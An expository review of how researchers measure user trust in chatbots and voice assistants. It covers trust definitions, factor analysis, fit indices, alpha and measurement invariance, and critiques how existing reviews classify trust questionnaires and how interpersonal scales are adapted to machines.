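# Measuring user trust in conversational AI, and whether trust scales made for people carry over to machines

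## What a trust questionnaire measures and how it is checked

Conversational AI is any system people use by talking or typing in ordinary language, such as a voice assistant or a chatbot. Researchers usually measure trust in these systems with a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use one. Few of these questionnaires were originally about AI. Some were about other people, some about shops or websites, and some about automation such as autopilots. Someone who needs a questionnaire for a chatbot usually adapts an old one, which may mean only replacing one noun with another. To judge whether the adapted questions still work, researchers need to know what the originals measured and how to check this.

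A woman asks a chatbot whether she can safely combine two medicines, then rates the statement "I can trust the system" 6 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Her 6 could mean that she thinks the answer was correct, that she believes the company behind the chatbot doesn't want to mislead her, or that she is going to take the tablets. She may also give most things a 6. Edwards and Sanoubari (2019), in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, found a similar range of meanings in earlier interviews and user studies. Some people who brought up trust were worried about what happened to their data, while others doubted the assistant's competence.

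### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. According to Scharowski and colleagues, this is the most widely used definition in research on people and AI. Under this definition, someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France, already knowing the answer, doesn't need to trust it because they have nothing at stake.

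Calling trust an attitude also places it between perceived trustworthiness and reliance, which people often confuse with it. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's belief that the chatbot has qualities that would justify trust, such as knowledge of medicines. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the tablets it recommends.

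The three do not always go together. The woman might rely on the chatbot without trusting it because it is midnight and every pharmacy is shut, or trust it but not rely on it because she is a nurse and trusts herself more. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the factors that can keep people from acting on their attitudes. In *Definition, conceptualisation and measurement of trust* (2022), the report of a working group on conversational agents, Porcheron, Lee and colleagues add that behaviour indicates trust only where users have a choice, and that people may disclose private information to a persuasive system they do not trust. Counting how often people follow a chatbot's advice is therefore a poor substitute for a trust questionnaire, and questionnaire scores are an uncertain guide to how often people will follow that advice.

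Actual trustworthiness is a property of the system. Users can only report how trustworthy the chatbot seems to them, so finding out whether it is right about medicines requires testing the chatbot itself.

Much of the vocabulary for describing how it looks comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, went through earlier lists of the qualities that make one person trust another, some of them ten items long, and reduced them to three:

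- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A capable and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might tell the company about a mistake the employee had confessed, while a kind mentor who lacks ability might harm the employee's career. The qualities can vary independently, and too little of any one may be enough to undermine trust.

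Mayer and colleagues kept all three qualities separate from trust, which they defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. That willingness depends on the perceived qualities and on the person's general readiness to trust anybody. The person takes a risk when their trust outweighs the danger they see. Lee and See would class a willingness as an intention, which comes a step after an attitude, so the two definitions differ slightly, but both separate trust from the judgement that precedes it and the act that follows.

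Questionnaires often do not separate trust from perceived trustworthiness. "The chatbot is competent" is an item (one statement or question) about perceived trustworthiness, while "I would follow its advice without checking" comes closer to trust as Mayer and colleagues meant it. Scharowski and colleagues object that some supposed trust questionnaires cover capability and benevolence but not trust itself. In 1995, Mayer and colleagues had already called trust the hardest part of their model to measure. They also held that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?", which is missing from the statement the woman rated.

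Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines by turning the three qualities into three kinds of information about a system. Ability became performance, which covers what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity became process, which covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence became purpose, which covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the chatbot, performance might be the share of correct answers, process the way it arrives at them, and purpose what the company made it for. Purpose is the loosest match, because benevolence was a feeling toward one particular person, while a user can learn a designer's intention only if somebody communicates it.

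### From trust to an answer

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. Researchers treat it as a factor, an unobserved quantity that they infer from items whose answers rise and fall together. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the usual model for a single item:

*x* = *ν* + *λη* + *ε*

The answer *x* equals the item's intercept *ν*, plus the item's loading *λ* times the person's trust *η*, plus error *ε*.

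In an invented example, trust is measured in standard deviations from the sample average, and the item "I can trust the system" has an intercept of 4.5 and a loading of 1.2. People with average trust will then answer 4.5 on average, and people one standard deviation above them will answer 5.7. If the woman is in the second group, her 6 contains an error of 0.3, which covers everything besides trust that moved her answer, from a liking for high numbers to some quirk in the wording. Researchers cannot separate these influences using a single answer. This is the main reason they use a scale, a set of items whose answers they combine, since errors peculiar to one item partly cancel out over several.

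Researchers usually report loadings in standardised form. When each item depends on one factor only, the standardised loading is the correlation between the item and its factor, and its square is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how people look for health information, used 11 adapted items about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools". Their loadings ran from .60 to .95, so the weakest item's factor accounted for 36% of its variation, and the strongest item's for about 90%. The researchers then averaged all 11 answers into one trust score, weighting them equally. This is common practice, and it assumes that the items belong together.

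### Factor analysis and fit

Factor analysis tests that assumption. If a single factor is the only influence two items share, the correlation between their answers should equal the product of their standardised loadings. Items with loadings of .8 and .7, for example, should correlate at .56. A 12-item scale has 66 such correlations, and the analysis estimates the factors from them.

Exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that can reproduce the correlations between items, without the researcher specifying beforehand which items go together. It then rotates the solution so that each item loads mainly on one factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the number of factors and which items belong to each, then tests how well that structure reproduces the correlations in the data. It is best to run the two analyses on different people, because a structure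 found in one set of answers probably reflects some chance patterns in that set. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of emotional support from large language models (the systems behind current chatbots), split its sample at random and kept 672 people for the confirmatory half.

No model reproduces the data exactly, so researchers use indices to judge the misfit. Two of the three common indices are calculated from χ², a statistic for total misfit, and the degrees of freedom (*df*), the number of pieces of information in the data minus the number of parameters estimated.

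- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model implies. The customary cutoff is .08 or lower.
- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1))] for a sample of *N* people. It spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom, which penalises needlessly complicated models. The customary cutoff is below .06.
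- CFI, the comparative fit index, is 1 − (χ² − *df*) / (χ²₀ − *df*₀), where the zeros mark a baseline model in which the items have nothing to do with one another. It gives the improvement over that baseline, and the customary cutoff is .95 or higher.

These cutoffs come from Hu and Bentler's (1999) *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*, which used simulations and concluded that most of the older rules of thumb were too lenient. In such simulations, researchers generate artificial data from a known structure, fit a wrong model to the data and see what values the indices take. The older rules are still used. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* rated its CFI of .940 as good against a threshold of .90, but that value falls just short of Hu and Bentler's standard. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit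 indices*, reject both thresholds, arguing that a cutoff holds only for data resembling the simulations that produced it. Their objection is strong, but applied papers mostly still use the fixed values, so readers need to know them to follow the arguments.

The indices can also conflict. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale of trust in AI that Choung and colleagues had based partly on the three qualities of Mayer and colleagues. Choung and colleagues had run an exploratory analysis, which put benevolence and integrity together in one factor, "human-like trust", and left competence as a second, "functionality trust". The 2026 study compared that structure with the original three factors. The two-factor model passed easily on CFI (.955) and SRMR (.035) but clearly failed on RMSEA (.106). The three-factor model scored almost identically (.957, .034 and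 .107), so fit was no basis for choosing between them. The researchers dropped the third factor because benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, which means that these respondents barely distinguished the two.

### Validity

Even an excellent fit shows only that the items group as the researcher predicted. The items might still all reflect general liking for the product rather than trust. Validity is how far a scale measures what its makers say it measures, and researchers look for three kinds of evidence of it.

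Convergent validity means that scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same attitude or a closely related one. Discriminant validity, which some papers call divergent validity, means that scores correlate more weakly with measures of different things, and that the factors within a scale can be distinguished from one another. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with something outside the scale that should be related to trust.

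With a correlation of .966, the two factors fail a common test of discriminant validity. The test requires the square root of each factor's average variance extracted (the average share of variation in its items that the factor explains) to be larger than the correlation between the factors. The square roots were .814 and .899, so the two factors were more strongly related to each other than to the items meant to measure them.

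To test criterion validity, Scharowski and colleagues showed some people a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and others a chatbot that claimed 50 was bigger than 5000. A trust scale on which the two chatbots scored similarly would be hard to defend.

### Why a high alpha proves little

The figure that papers report most readily is Cronbach's alpha. It is a measure of reliability, meaning how consistently a scale's items measure something. For standardised items it depends on two quantities, the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

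*α* = *k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

Five items that correlate at .5 have an alpha of 2.5 / 3, or .83, and twelve items that correlate at only .3 have an alpha of 3.6 / 4.3, or .84. The second alpha is slightly higher, despite the much weaker correlations, because the scale is longer. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, criticised the habit of treating anything above .70 as adequate without regard to length. To reach an alpha of .80, three items need an average correlation of .57, while ten need only .28.

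A larger problem than length is that alpha can be high even when a scale measures two unrelated things. Cortina calculated it for 12 items in two sets of six, with correlations of .7 within each set and zero between them. In a chatbot questionnaire, six items might ask whether the chatbot is competent and six whether the company handles data honestly. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is about .32, and alpha is .85. The formula uses only the average, so alpha would be the same if every pair correlated at .32. The total score can also hide the difference between the two sets, since a user who gives the chatbot 7 for competence and 1 for honesty gets the same total as a user who answers 4 throughout. Alpha is useful once factor analysis has shown that a scale has a single dimension. On its own, it shows that the items measure something consistently, but not what they measure or whether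 it is one thing or several.

### Comparing groups

Most trust studies make comparisons, such as between two countries or two chatbots. These comparisons also require measurement invariance, which means that people with the same trust answer the items alike, whatever their group or the thing they are rating. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the psychometrician William Meredith's formal definition. In the notation used above, it is *F*(*x* | *η*, *g*) = *F*(*x* | *η*), which means that once a person's trust *η* is known, knowing their group *g* does not help to predict their answers *x*.

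Researchers test the condition in stages. They fit one confirmatory model to all the groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and check how much the fit worsens at each stage. They commonly take a drop in CFI of more than about .01 as a sign that the groups differ. Leitgöb and colleagues list what each stage allows.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What one may compare |
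|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same items on the same factors | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Structure and loadings | How strongly trust goes with other things, such as age (unstandardised coefficients) |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts | Average levels of trust as well |

Equal loadings mean that one more unit of trust changes an answer by the same amount in each group, but the intercepts may still differ. If people in one country give an item higher ratings than equally trusting people elsewhere, the item has a higher intercept in that country, and a difference in average scores may reflect the item alone rather than a difference in trust. A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal error variances, but it allows no comparisons beyond those the third level allows.

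Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which at least two items per factor have equal loadings and intercepts across groups and the rest may vary. Leitgöb and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether partial invariance is enough, though recent simulations support it under a range of conditions. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which introduced a new trust scale, found equal loadings across nationalities but had to let some intercepts differ. A 2014 review by Davidov and colleagues found that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences tested for invariance, though Leitgöb and colleagues say that testing has since become considerably more common.

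### Three families of scale

The trust scales that researchers use, whether or not they have been checked in these ways, fall into three families. Interpersonal scales were written for trust between people or are based on a theory of it, such as the model of Mayer and colleagues. Technology scales were written for machines, software or automation. Of these, AI research most often uses the Jian scale, a set of 12 items that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Purpose-built scales were developed specifically for AI or conversational systems, and researchers are still producing new ones, such as the questionnaire in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026).

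## Which questionnaires are used for voice assistants and chatbots

Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues (2024) made the fullest count of the questionnaires that researchers give to users of voice assistants and chatbots, in *Evaluating privacy, security, and trust perceptions in conversational AI*. They concluded that only a minority of studies use trust scales made for technology, which they found concerning because these assistants are technical systems. This conclusion depends heavily on how they sorted the scales. If one sorts the same scales by what they were originally designed to measure trust in, about half come from research on machines of some kind. Much of the rest comes from research on online shops and payment services, and less than one might expect comes from research on trust between people.

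### The 2024 review

The review combines two searches, one for studies of privacy and security and one for studies of trust. For the trust search, Leschanowsky and colleagues looked in five databases (ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus, Web of Science and SpringerLink) for abstracts that combined "trust" with a term such as "chatbot", "voice assistant" or "Siri". They found 3,385 records, or 2,911 without duplicates. They kept 168 after screening titles and abstracts, and 51 after checking the full texts. They found seven more by following citations backwards and forwards, for a total of 58. The database searches ended in June 2023.

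Of the 58 papers, 47 (81%) were purely quantitative, six mixed numbers with interviews or open questions, and five were purely qualitative. Half were about voice systems and 36% were about text chatbots. The remaining 14% took place in virtual reality, where people also spoke to the system, so almost two-thirds of the papers involved speech. The quantitative studies had 273 participants on average, mostly crowd workers or students, though one had only 13. Only one study across both searches was about ChatGPT. The review therefore covers research on Alexa, Siri and customer-service bots, but little on chatbots built on large language models.

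The reviewers listed the studies' constructs, meaning the attitudes or qualities that researchers wanted each set of items to measure. They counted 55 constructs under trust in general, 11 under technology and trust, and 25 in a group named after Mayer, which covers qualities such as competence, benevolence and integrity.

Definitions of trust vary widely in the general group. In one study, trust meant how safe a mobile payment is and how little it harms privacy. Another included trust in the brand, and a third defined trust as the belief that an entity will cooperate without exploiting its clients' vulnerabilities. According to the reviewers, the constructs in the technology group derive from only two scales, the Jian scale and a recent scale of human-computer trust. The reviewers credit the recent scale to Gupta and colleagues in their text, but in their appendix they cite Gulati, Sousa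 and Lamas, whose Human-Computer Trust Scale fits the description.

### A recount by original target

The appendix to the published review lists each construct in its own row, with the paper that measured it and the source of the items, so readers can check the grouping. The grouping is inconsistent, because five of the 11 technology rows cite the Jian scale and so do five rows in the general group. Leschanowsky and colleagues called this confusing but left the scale in both groups.

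Five more rows in the general group cite Komiak and Benbasat (2006), who studied shoppers' trust in recommendation agents, programs that ask about a shopper's needs and suggest products. These agents are surely technology, and they resemble chatbots more than autopilots do.

The table below sorts the rows of both groups by what the cited source originally asked people to trust.

| What the source asked people to trust | Rows under trust in general | Rows under technology and trust |
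|---|---|---|
| People, individually or in general | 7 | 0 |
| A seller, brand, website or online service | 16 | 0 |
| A recommendation agent | 5 | 0 |
| Automation, robots, software or other technology | 12 | 7 |
| A chatbot or voice assistant | 6 | 0 |
| Several of these, or something else | 8 | 0 |
| No source given | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 55 | 11 |

Of the 61 rows that name a source, 30 (49%) name one about a recommendation agent, a chatbot or voice assistant, or some other technology. The reviewers themselves grouped 11 of 66 rows (17%) under technology.

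The recount depends on which rows are counted as technology scales. Counting only the fourth line of the table, on the grounds that technology scales should be about technology in general, gives 19 of 61 rows (31%). Also counting mixed rows with at least one source about a machine gives 37 (61%). Technology scales are therefore in the minority only under the narrower definition. The figure of 17% is hard to defend under either definition, because it leaves out half of the rows that cite the Jian scale.

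A more reliable result is that few of the general rows trace back to research on trust between people. Seven do, including three that cite Mayer and colleagues and one that cites a scale of general trust in others. Sixteen trace back to research on commerce, such as studies of online shopping, food-ordering apps and mobile payment. Half of those 16 come from studies that extend a standard model of technology adoption, such as the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts whether people will adopt a system from how useful and easy to use they find it. Researchers in that tradition had already written trust items for earlier consumer technologies and probably reused them for newer ones.

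Some scales have changed target more than once. Behera and colleagues studied chatbots for business customers and took their trust items from Kasilingam, who had studied shopping chatbots. Kasilingam's row cites two studies of mobile commerce. The recount puts Behera's row under chatbots because it uses only the immediate source, but going one step further back would put the row under sellers. Similarly, Seymour took a trust measure from a study of smart homes, and the row for that study cites Mayer and colleagues. Tracing every scale to its origin would move some rows from machines to shops or people, but the appendix alone isn't enough to do this.

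The 55 general rows come from 44 papers, because some papers have more than one row. Fahn and Riener's study accounts for three of those rows, two of which cite the Jian scale, once for trust and once for mistrust. The five rows that cite Komiak and Benbasat come from three papers, all of which measured emotional trust and cognitive trust separately, though one gave no source for its cognitive items. Counting papers instead of rows across both groups makes little difference to the balance, since 26 of the 51 papers that name a source used at least one source about a machine. These figures are not shares of the 58 trust papers, because the appendix seems to include papers from the privacy search as well.

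Some rows also appear to contain errors. The earliest trust paper in the review dates from 2018, but three of the 11 technology rows list papers from 2005, 2009 and 2013, and a general row lists one from 2002. These may be sources entered in the wrong column. Removing them leaves eight technology rows, and the recount stays at 49%.

The Mayer group is harder to check. It has 29 rows in the appendix instead of the stated 25, and rows for the same quality repeat the same references. For example, all five benevolence rows cite the same three works. Five research teams are unlikely to have chosen the same three, so the reviewers probably pooled the references, which hides which team borrowed from which work.

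Sixteen of the 29 rows cite only work on machines, such as Elkins and Derrick's 2013 study of a talking on-screen agent. The reviewers questioned how far a model of trust within organisations suits conversational AI, which is a fair question about the theory. But many of the items had appeared in research on machines before anyone gave them to chatbot users, so "interpersonal" describes the origin of the ideas better than the wording of the items.

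### The scales behind the citations

Six rows cite the 1995 article by Mayer and colleagues, which set out a model but contained no questionnaire. Mayer and Davis published a questionnaire four years later, after asking employees about their company's top management. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar wrote one about a website that offered legal advice, and McKnight later developed a scale for software with Carter, Thatcher and Clay. The following table compares these three questionnaires with the Jian scale and the scales by Komiak and Benbasat and by Gulati, Sousa and Lamas.

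| Scale | Year | Original target | Number of items | Example item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Davis | 1999 | A company's top management | 17 on ability, benevolence and integrity, 4 on trust | "Top management is very capable of performing its job." |
| Jian scale | 2000 | Automated systems | 12 | "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs." |
| McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar | 2002 | A legal-advice website | 11 on beliefs about the site | "LegalAdvice.com is truthful in its dealings with me." |
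| Komiak and Benbasat | 2006 | A recommendation agent (RA) for online shopping | 11 | "I feel secure about relying on this RA for my decision." |
| McKnight, Carter, Thatcher and Clay | 2011 | Software, with Excel as the example | 11 on beliefs about the program | "Excel is a very reliable piece of software." |
| Gulati, Sousa and Lamas | 2019 | Intelligent computer systems | 12 | "I believe that … will act in my best interest." |

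In the trust appendix, the Jian scale and the 2002 scale for websites each appear in ten rows, but six of the website scale's rows are competence rows with pooled references. Ten rows also cite a 2015 study by Lankton, McKnight and Tripp, who considered human-like qualities such as integrity alongside technical ones such as reliability, so that researchers could see which suited a given technology better. Weidmüller used this approach for voice assistants and reported human-like and machine-like trustworthiness separately. The scale by Gulati and colleagues appears only twice, but it was four years old when the searches ended.

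The example items show that a scale's original target is a poor guide to its content. The Excel item is about whether a program works. The Jian scale was also written for machines, but it includes an item about a system's intent, and the item from Gulati and colleagues could be about a lawyer or a friend. A researcher who picks a technology scale to avoid questions about motives may therefore still end up with them.

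### What later reviews add

In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) sorted questionnaires by content. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and the ACM Digital Library for work published before December 2023, found 1,283 records and kept 45 articles. They applied stricter rules than the 2024 review, accepting only journal articles, which they expected to have better psychometric methods, and only questionnaires with more than one item. Eleven of the 45 articles were about virtual assistants or chatbots, and the others covered systems ranging from medical AI to fake-news detectors.

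Thirteen of the articles used the definition of trust from Mayer and colleagues, and another 13 gave no clear definition. Three used McKnight's account of trust in technology, which covers functionality, reliability and helpfulness, and two used Lee and See's. Interpersonal theory is more prominent in these definitions than in the recount because a study can use Mayer and colleagues' definition and still take its questionnaire items from a study of online shopping.

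Aquilino and colleagues summarised the items in each questionnaire as attributes and classed each attribute as cognitive or affective, but they did not tally the source scales. Cognitive attributes, such as competence and reliability, concern whether the system can do its job. Affective attributes, such as benevolence and honesty, concern the kind of relationship a user might have with it. Of the 45 studies, 43 measured cognitive attributes and about half measured affective ones. Seven of the 11 studies of assistants and chatbots included affective attributes, and two of those seven measured only affective attributes.

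The division between cognitive and affective trust is debatable. Honesty is classed as affective, though a user can judge whether a chatbot tells the truth without feeling anything for it. For one study of content moderation, the categories appear to be reversed, with benevolence listed as cognitive and accuracy as affective.

Both reviews include a study by Hasan and colleagues of trust in Siri and loyalty to Apple, but they report different things about its questionnaire. The 2024 review traces the trust items to earlier research on the acceptance of voice assistants and classifies them under trust in general. The 2025 review reports that the items cover competence and honesty. A reader needs to know both where the items came from and what they cover to judge the questionnaire, and neither review gives both. Because they share this study, the two reviews are also not fully independent evidence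 about the field.

Reviews limited to conversational systems describe similar inconsistency. *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) analysed 40 articles and found notable inconsistencies in how researchers defined and measured trust. It grouped the predictors of trust into features of the user, the machine, the interaction, the social setting and the context. With so many possible causes and no common measure, it is hard to tell whether researchers disagree about what makes people trust a chatbot or only about what counts as trust.

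*Trust in trust* (Al-Othmani and de Vries, 2025) is a scoping review, which maps a field instead of pooling its results, of how systematically researchers design conversational agents for trust. Most of the work was well grounded in theory, but the theories, the design features researchers manipulated and the measures all differed widely, and papers did not always explain how the three were connected. Counting the scales in use would not reveal this problem. For example, researchers might cite a theory of benevolence, change how quickly the chatbot replies and then measure trust with items about reliability. Even if each choice were reasonable on its own, the results would provide little evidence about the theory.

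Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues were looking for a trust questionnaire for their own study of chatbots. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, they drew on Ng and Zhang's review and on Bach, Khan and colleagues' earlier review of 23 studies, *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*. They concluded that researchers commonly write their own trust measures or adapt existing ones. They considered the scale by Gulati and colleagues the most rigorous available, but it accounts for two of the 66 rows in the recount.

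The reviews agree that researchers have no standard definition of trust in conversational AI and no standard questionnaire for it. They do not establish which scale is most common, because one review counts constructs, another counts attributes of items, and the others count whole articles. Leschanowsky and colleagues would like researchers to compare existing scales on conversational AI, and they suggest a modular questionnaire from which each study could take the parts it needs. Aquilino and colleagues would instead match the questionnaire to the system, with more affective items for assistants that seem human and more cognitive ones for tools that do not.

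### Reviews from the period of large language models

Most of the studies in these reviews predate the wide use of large language models. Only one of the 45 articles in the 2025 review names ChatGPT as its subject, and it measured trust as believability and credibility.

*Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, a thesis by Akyurt (2026), is the review that comes closest to filling the gap. Akyurt screened 840 studies and included 63 peer-reviewed studies of AI and robots published between 2023 and 2026. For each one, she recorded the trust scale, its original authors, whether all the items were present and whether the researchers had changed any. These are the most important details missing from the 2024 appendix. She also coded 263 items as measuring performance, benevolence, integrity or overall trust. The first three categories closely follow the qualities of Mayer and colleagues,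 with performance in place of ability. The fourth separates items such as "I trust this system" from judgements about the system's qualities. The sample is not limited to conversational AI, so its totals are not directly comparable with those for voice assistants and chatbots.

*The Architecture of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026) reviews 57 peer-reviewed studies and builds a framework covering how researchers conceive of trust in AI, whether that trust rests on reasoning or emotion, and what produces it. The paper is more about theory than questionnaires, but its distinction between cognitive and emotional trust is the same one that Komiak and Benbasat measured in online shoppers 20 years earlier.

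Individual studies suggest that researchers are also applying older scales to newer systems. For example, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a scale by Choung and colleagues. Aquilino and colleagues list its use in an earlier study of voice assistants, where it covered competence, safety, benevolence and integrity.

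## The case for scales written for trust between people

Few questionnaires for chatbot users come straight from research on trust between people, but there is a serious argument that more of them should. The argument starts with experiments, begun in 1994, in which Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people applied social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes and ideas of "self" and "other". Later experiments found that people also traded information with computers much as they do with each other. Participants responded socially even though they knew they were using machines, a finding known as "computers are social actors". Seymour and Van Kleek (2021) review these experiments in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* and conclude that people cannot help responding socially to a device with a voice.

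Edwards and Sanoubari point out that both designers and users model interactions with chatbots on human conversation, so trust in a chatbot may have a social purpose too. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) describes Cassell and Bickmore's argument that software agents can earn trust in the ways people do. Their on-screen agent REA seemed more trustworthy when it made small talk, at least to extroverts. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) adds that users may believe a chatbot "knows" or "cares", and that they often trust it sooner and more than they would trust industrial automation. On this view, a questionnaire designed for autopilots would miss much of the trust users place in chatbots.

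The case for using interpersonal scales is clearest when people confide in a chatbot. A man who tells a chatbot that he has started drinking again may not care much whether the software is reliable. He wants it to listen, and he doesn't want anyone to use what he said against him. He would take much the same risk in telling a friend, and interpersonal scales have items about that risk.

Interpersonal scales may also allow researchers to compare trust in people and trust in machines directly. A clinic that wants to know whether patients trust its chatbot as much as its nurses needs items that make sense for both. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (2023) argues that three influences on trust between people, namely predictability, dependability and faith, can be adapted to AI agents.

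This argument is weakest where it moves from behaviour to questionnaires. Nass's participants responded automatically, whereas answering a questionnaire requires a considered judgement. Someone can thank Alexa every morning and still deny, when asked, that Alexa cares about them. The experiments are a good reason to study the social side of trust in chatbots, but they don't show that people answer questions about a chatbot as they would about a person.

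### Four scales and the relationships they assume

Interpersonal scales also differ in whom they are about. Julian Rotter's 1967 scale covers people in general, while Mayer and Davis (1999) studied trust in an employer's top management in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*. The item about a friend in the table below is worded as in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025).

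| Scale | Who is rated | What it covers | Example item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotter, 1967 | People in general, mostly strangers | A general expectation that others keep their word | "Most people answer public opinion polls honestly." |
| Johnson-George and Swap, 1982 | A named friend or other close person | Reliableness, emotional trust, general trust | "I could count on [name] to keep promises and commitments." |
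| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985 | A romantic partner | Predictability, dependability, faith | "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner." |
| Mayer and Davis, 1999 | An employer's top management | Ability, benevolence, integrity, trust | "Top management will go out of its way to help me." |

Rotter's 25 items measure a tendency to trust that isn't directed at anyone in particular, which Hoang, Tanner and colleagues (2024) call generalised trust in *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*. Some items are about politicians' promises or whether students cheat. Replacing a noun won't turn these into questions about one chatbot, but the scale can show whether someone who trusts a chatbot is simply a trusting person.

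Even scales of generalised trust are not interchangeable. When Hoang and colleagues gave students six of them, Rotter's scale correlated at .58 with a subscale about other people's reliability but at only .26 with one about their trustworthiness. A researcher who uses an interpersonal scale therefore still has to decide which kind of trust to measure.

Johnson-George and Swap's Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale is easier to adapt because each item has a space for a name, but it was written for close relationships. *Can I Trust You?* (2020) used it and another scale for close relationships in a robot-mediated support group. The researchers had found no validated measure of how group members' trust changes within a single session.

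Rempel, Holmes and Zanna assumed even more intimacy. According to PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology questionnaires, they studied 47 couples who had been together for nine years on average. One of their items is about whether the partner would cheat if there were no chance of getting caught. Items this intimate can be unsuitable even when the other party is human. *"What you say and how you say it" matters*, a study of smartphone messaging, adapted the scale to a chat partner called Mark or Sophie but left out the predictability items as too intimate.

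That study also reports taking 18 items from the faith and dependability subscales, but PsyToolkit's account of the 1985 paper lists only 12 items across the two. The study may have used a different version, since PsyToolkit warns that some online copies are worded differently from the original. Two studies that cite the same interpersonal scale may therefore have used different questions.

Mayer and Davis followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable performance appraisal system increased trust in top management. The items in their trust scale reflect the fact that managers can be unfair to employees or do them favours. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, adapted the scale to a simulated robot that advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. For some items, they only had to replace "top management"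 with "the robot". But this robot could not go out of its way to help, so they replaced the item about doing so with "The robot understands my goals in the mission." They also cut the integrity items from six to three, dropping two about justice and fairness and one that implied the robot would share its plans. They expanded the ability items to 13, seven of them about the robot's sensors.

These changes are sensible, but fitting an interpersonal scale better to a machine makes it less like the scale for people, and much of the promised comparison is lost. The robot's integrity score comes from half the items that produced the managers' score, and its ability score is largely about cameras and microphones.

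### From employers to sellers to chatbots

The model of Mayer and colleagues reached chatbot research mostly through studies of online shopping. In the early 2000s, David Gefen and, separately, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar applied its three qualities to trust on the web, usually calling ability "competence". In this setting, a customer's trust depended on whether the seller could complete the sale, would keep its promises and would not exploit the customer. Edwards and Sanoubari cite the website study by McKnight and colleagues as the precedent for treating trust in human-computer interaction as a willingness to be vulnerable.

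The precedent is weaker than it looks, because shoppers were still judging people. The business behind a website could keep a customer's money and send nothing. "LegalAdvice.com is truthful in its dealings with me" makes sense as a statement about an online firm. If a researcher replaces the site's name with "the chatbot", some users may think of the software and others of the company. For a shop's customer-service bot, the company may well be the right interpretation, and the old items may work nearly as well as before. The two interpretations differ more for someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot. The man who mentioned his drinking may find the chatbot kind and still worry about what the company does with the conversation.

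### Relationship questions about Alexa

Seymour and Van Kleek tested the social-actors argument more directly, by asking whether questions about human relationships make sense for voice assistants. They surveyed 500 voice assistant owners in the UK and used only the answers from the 328 Alexa owners in their main analysis. They took their relationship questions from Welch and Rubin's questionnaire, which is based on Mark Knapp's account of how communication changes as people grow closer.

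The researchers replaced "he" or "she" with "Alexa" and made statements about both parties one-sided by changing "we" to "I". They also ran two pilot surveys of 20 people each, in which participants marked items that seemed nonsensical. They removed an item only if more than 75% of respondents marked it, so an item that 15 out of 20 people found nonsensical could have stayed. Items about exchanging tokens of affection and about how others saw the relationship were removed, and fifteen items remained.

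Changing "we" to "I" turned a questionnaire about how close two people were into one about how attached a user is to a device. To take an invented example, "We tell each other personal things," which describes something two people do, becomes "I tell Alexa personal things," which describes one person's habit. Attachment to a device is closer to what psychologists call a parasocial relationship, the one-sided kind that audiences have with performers.

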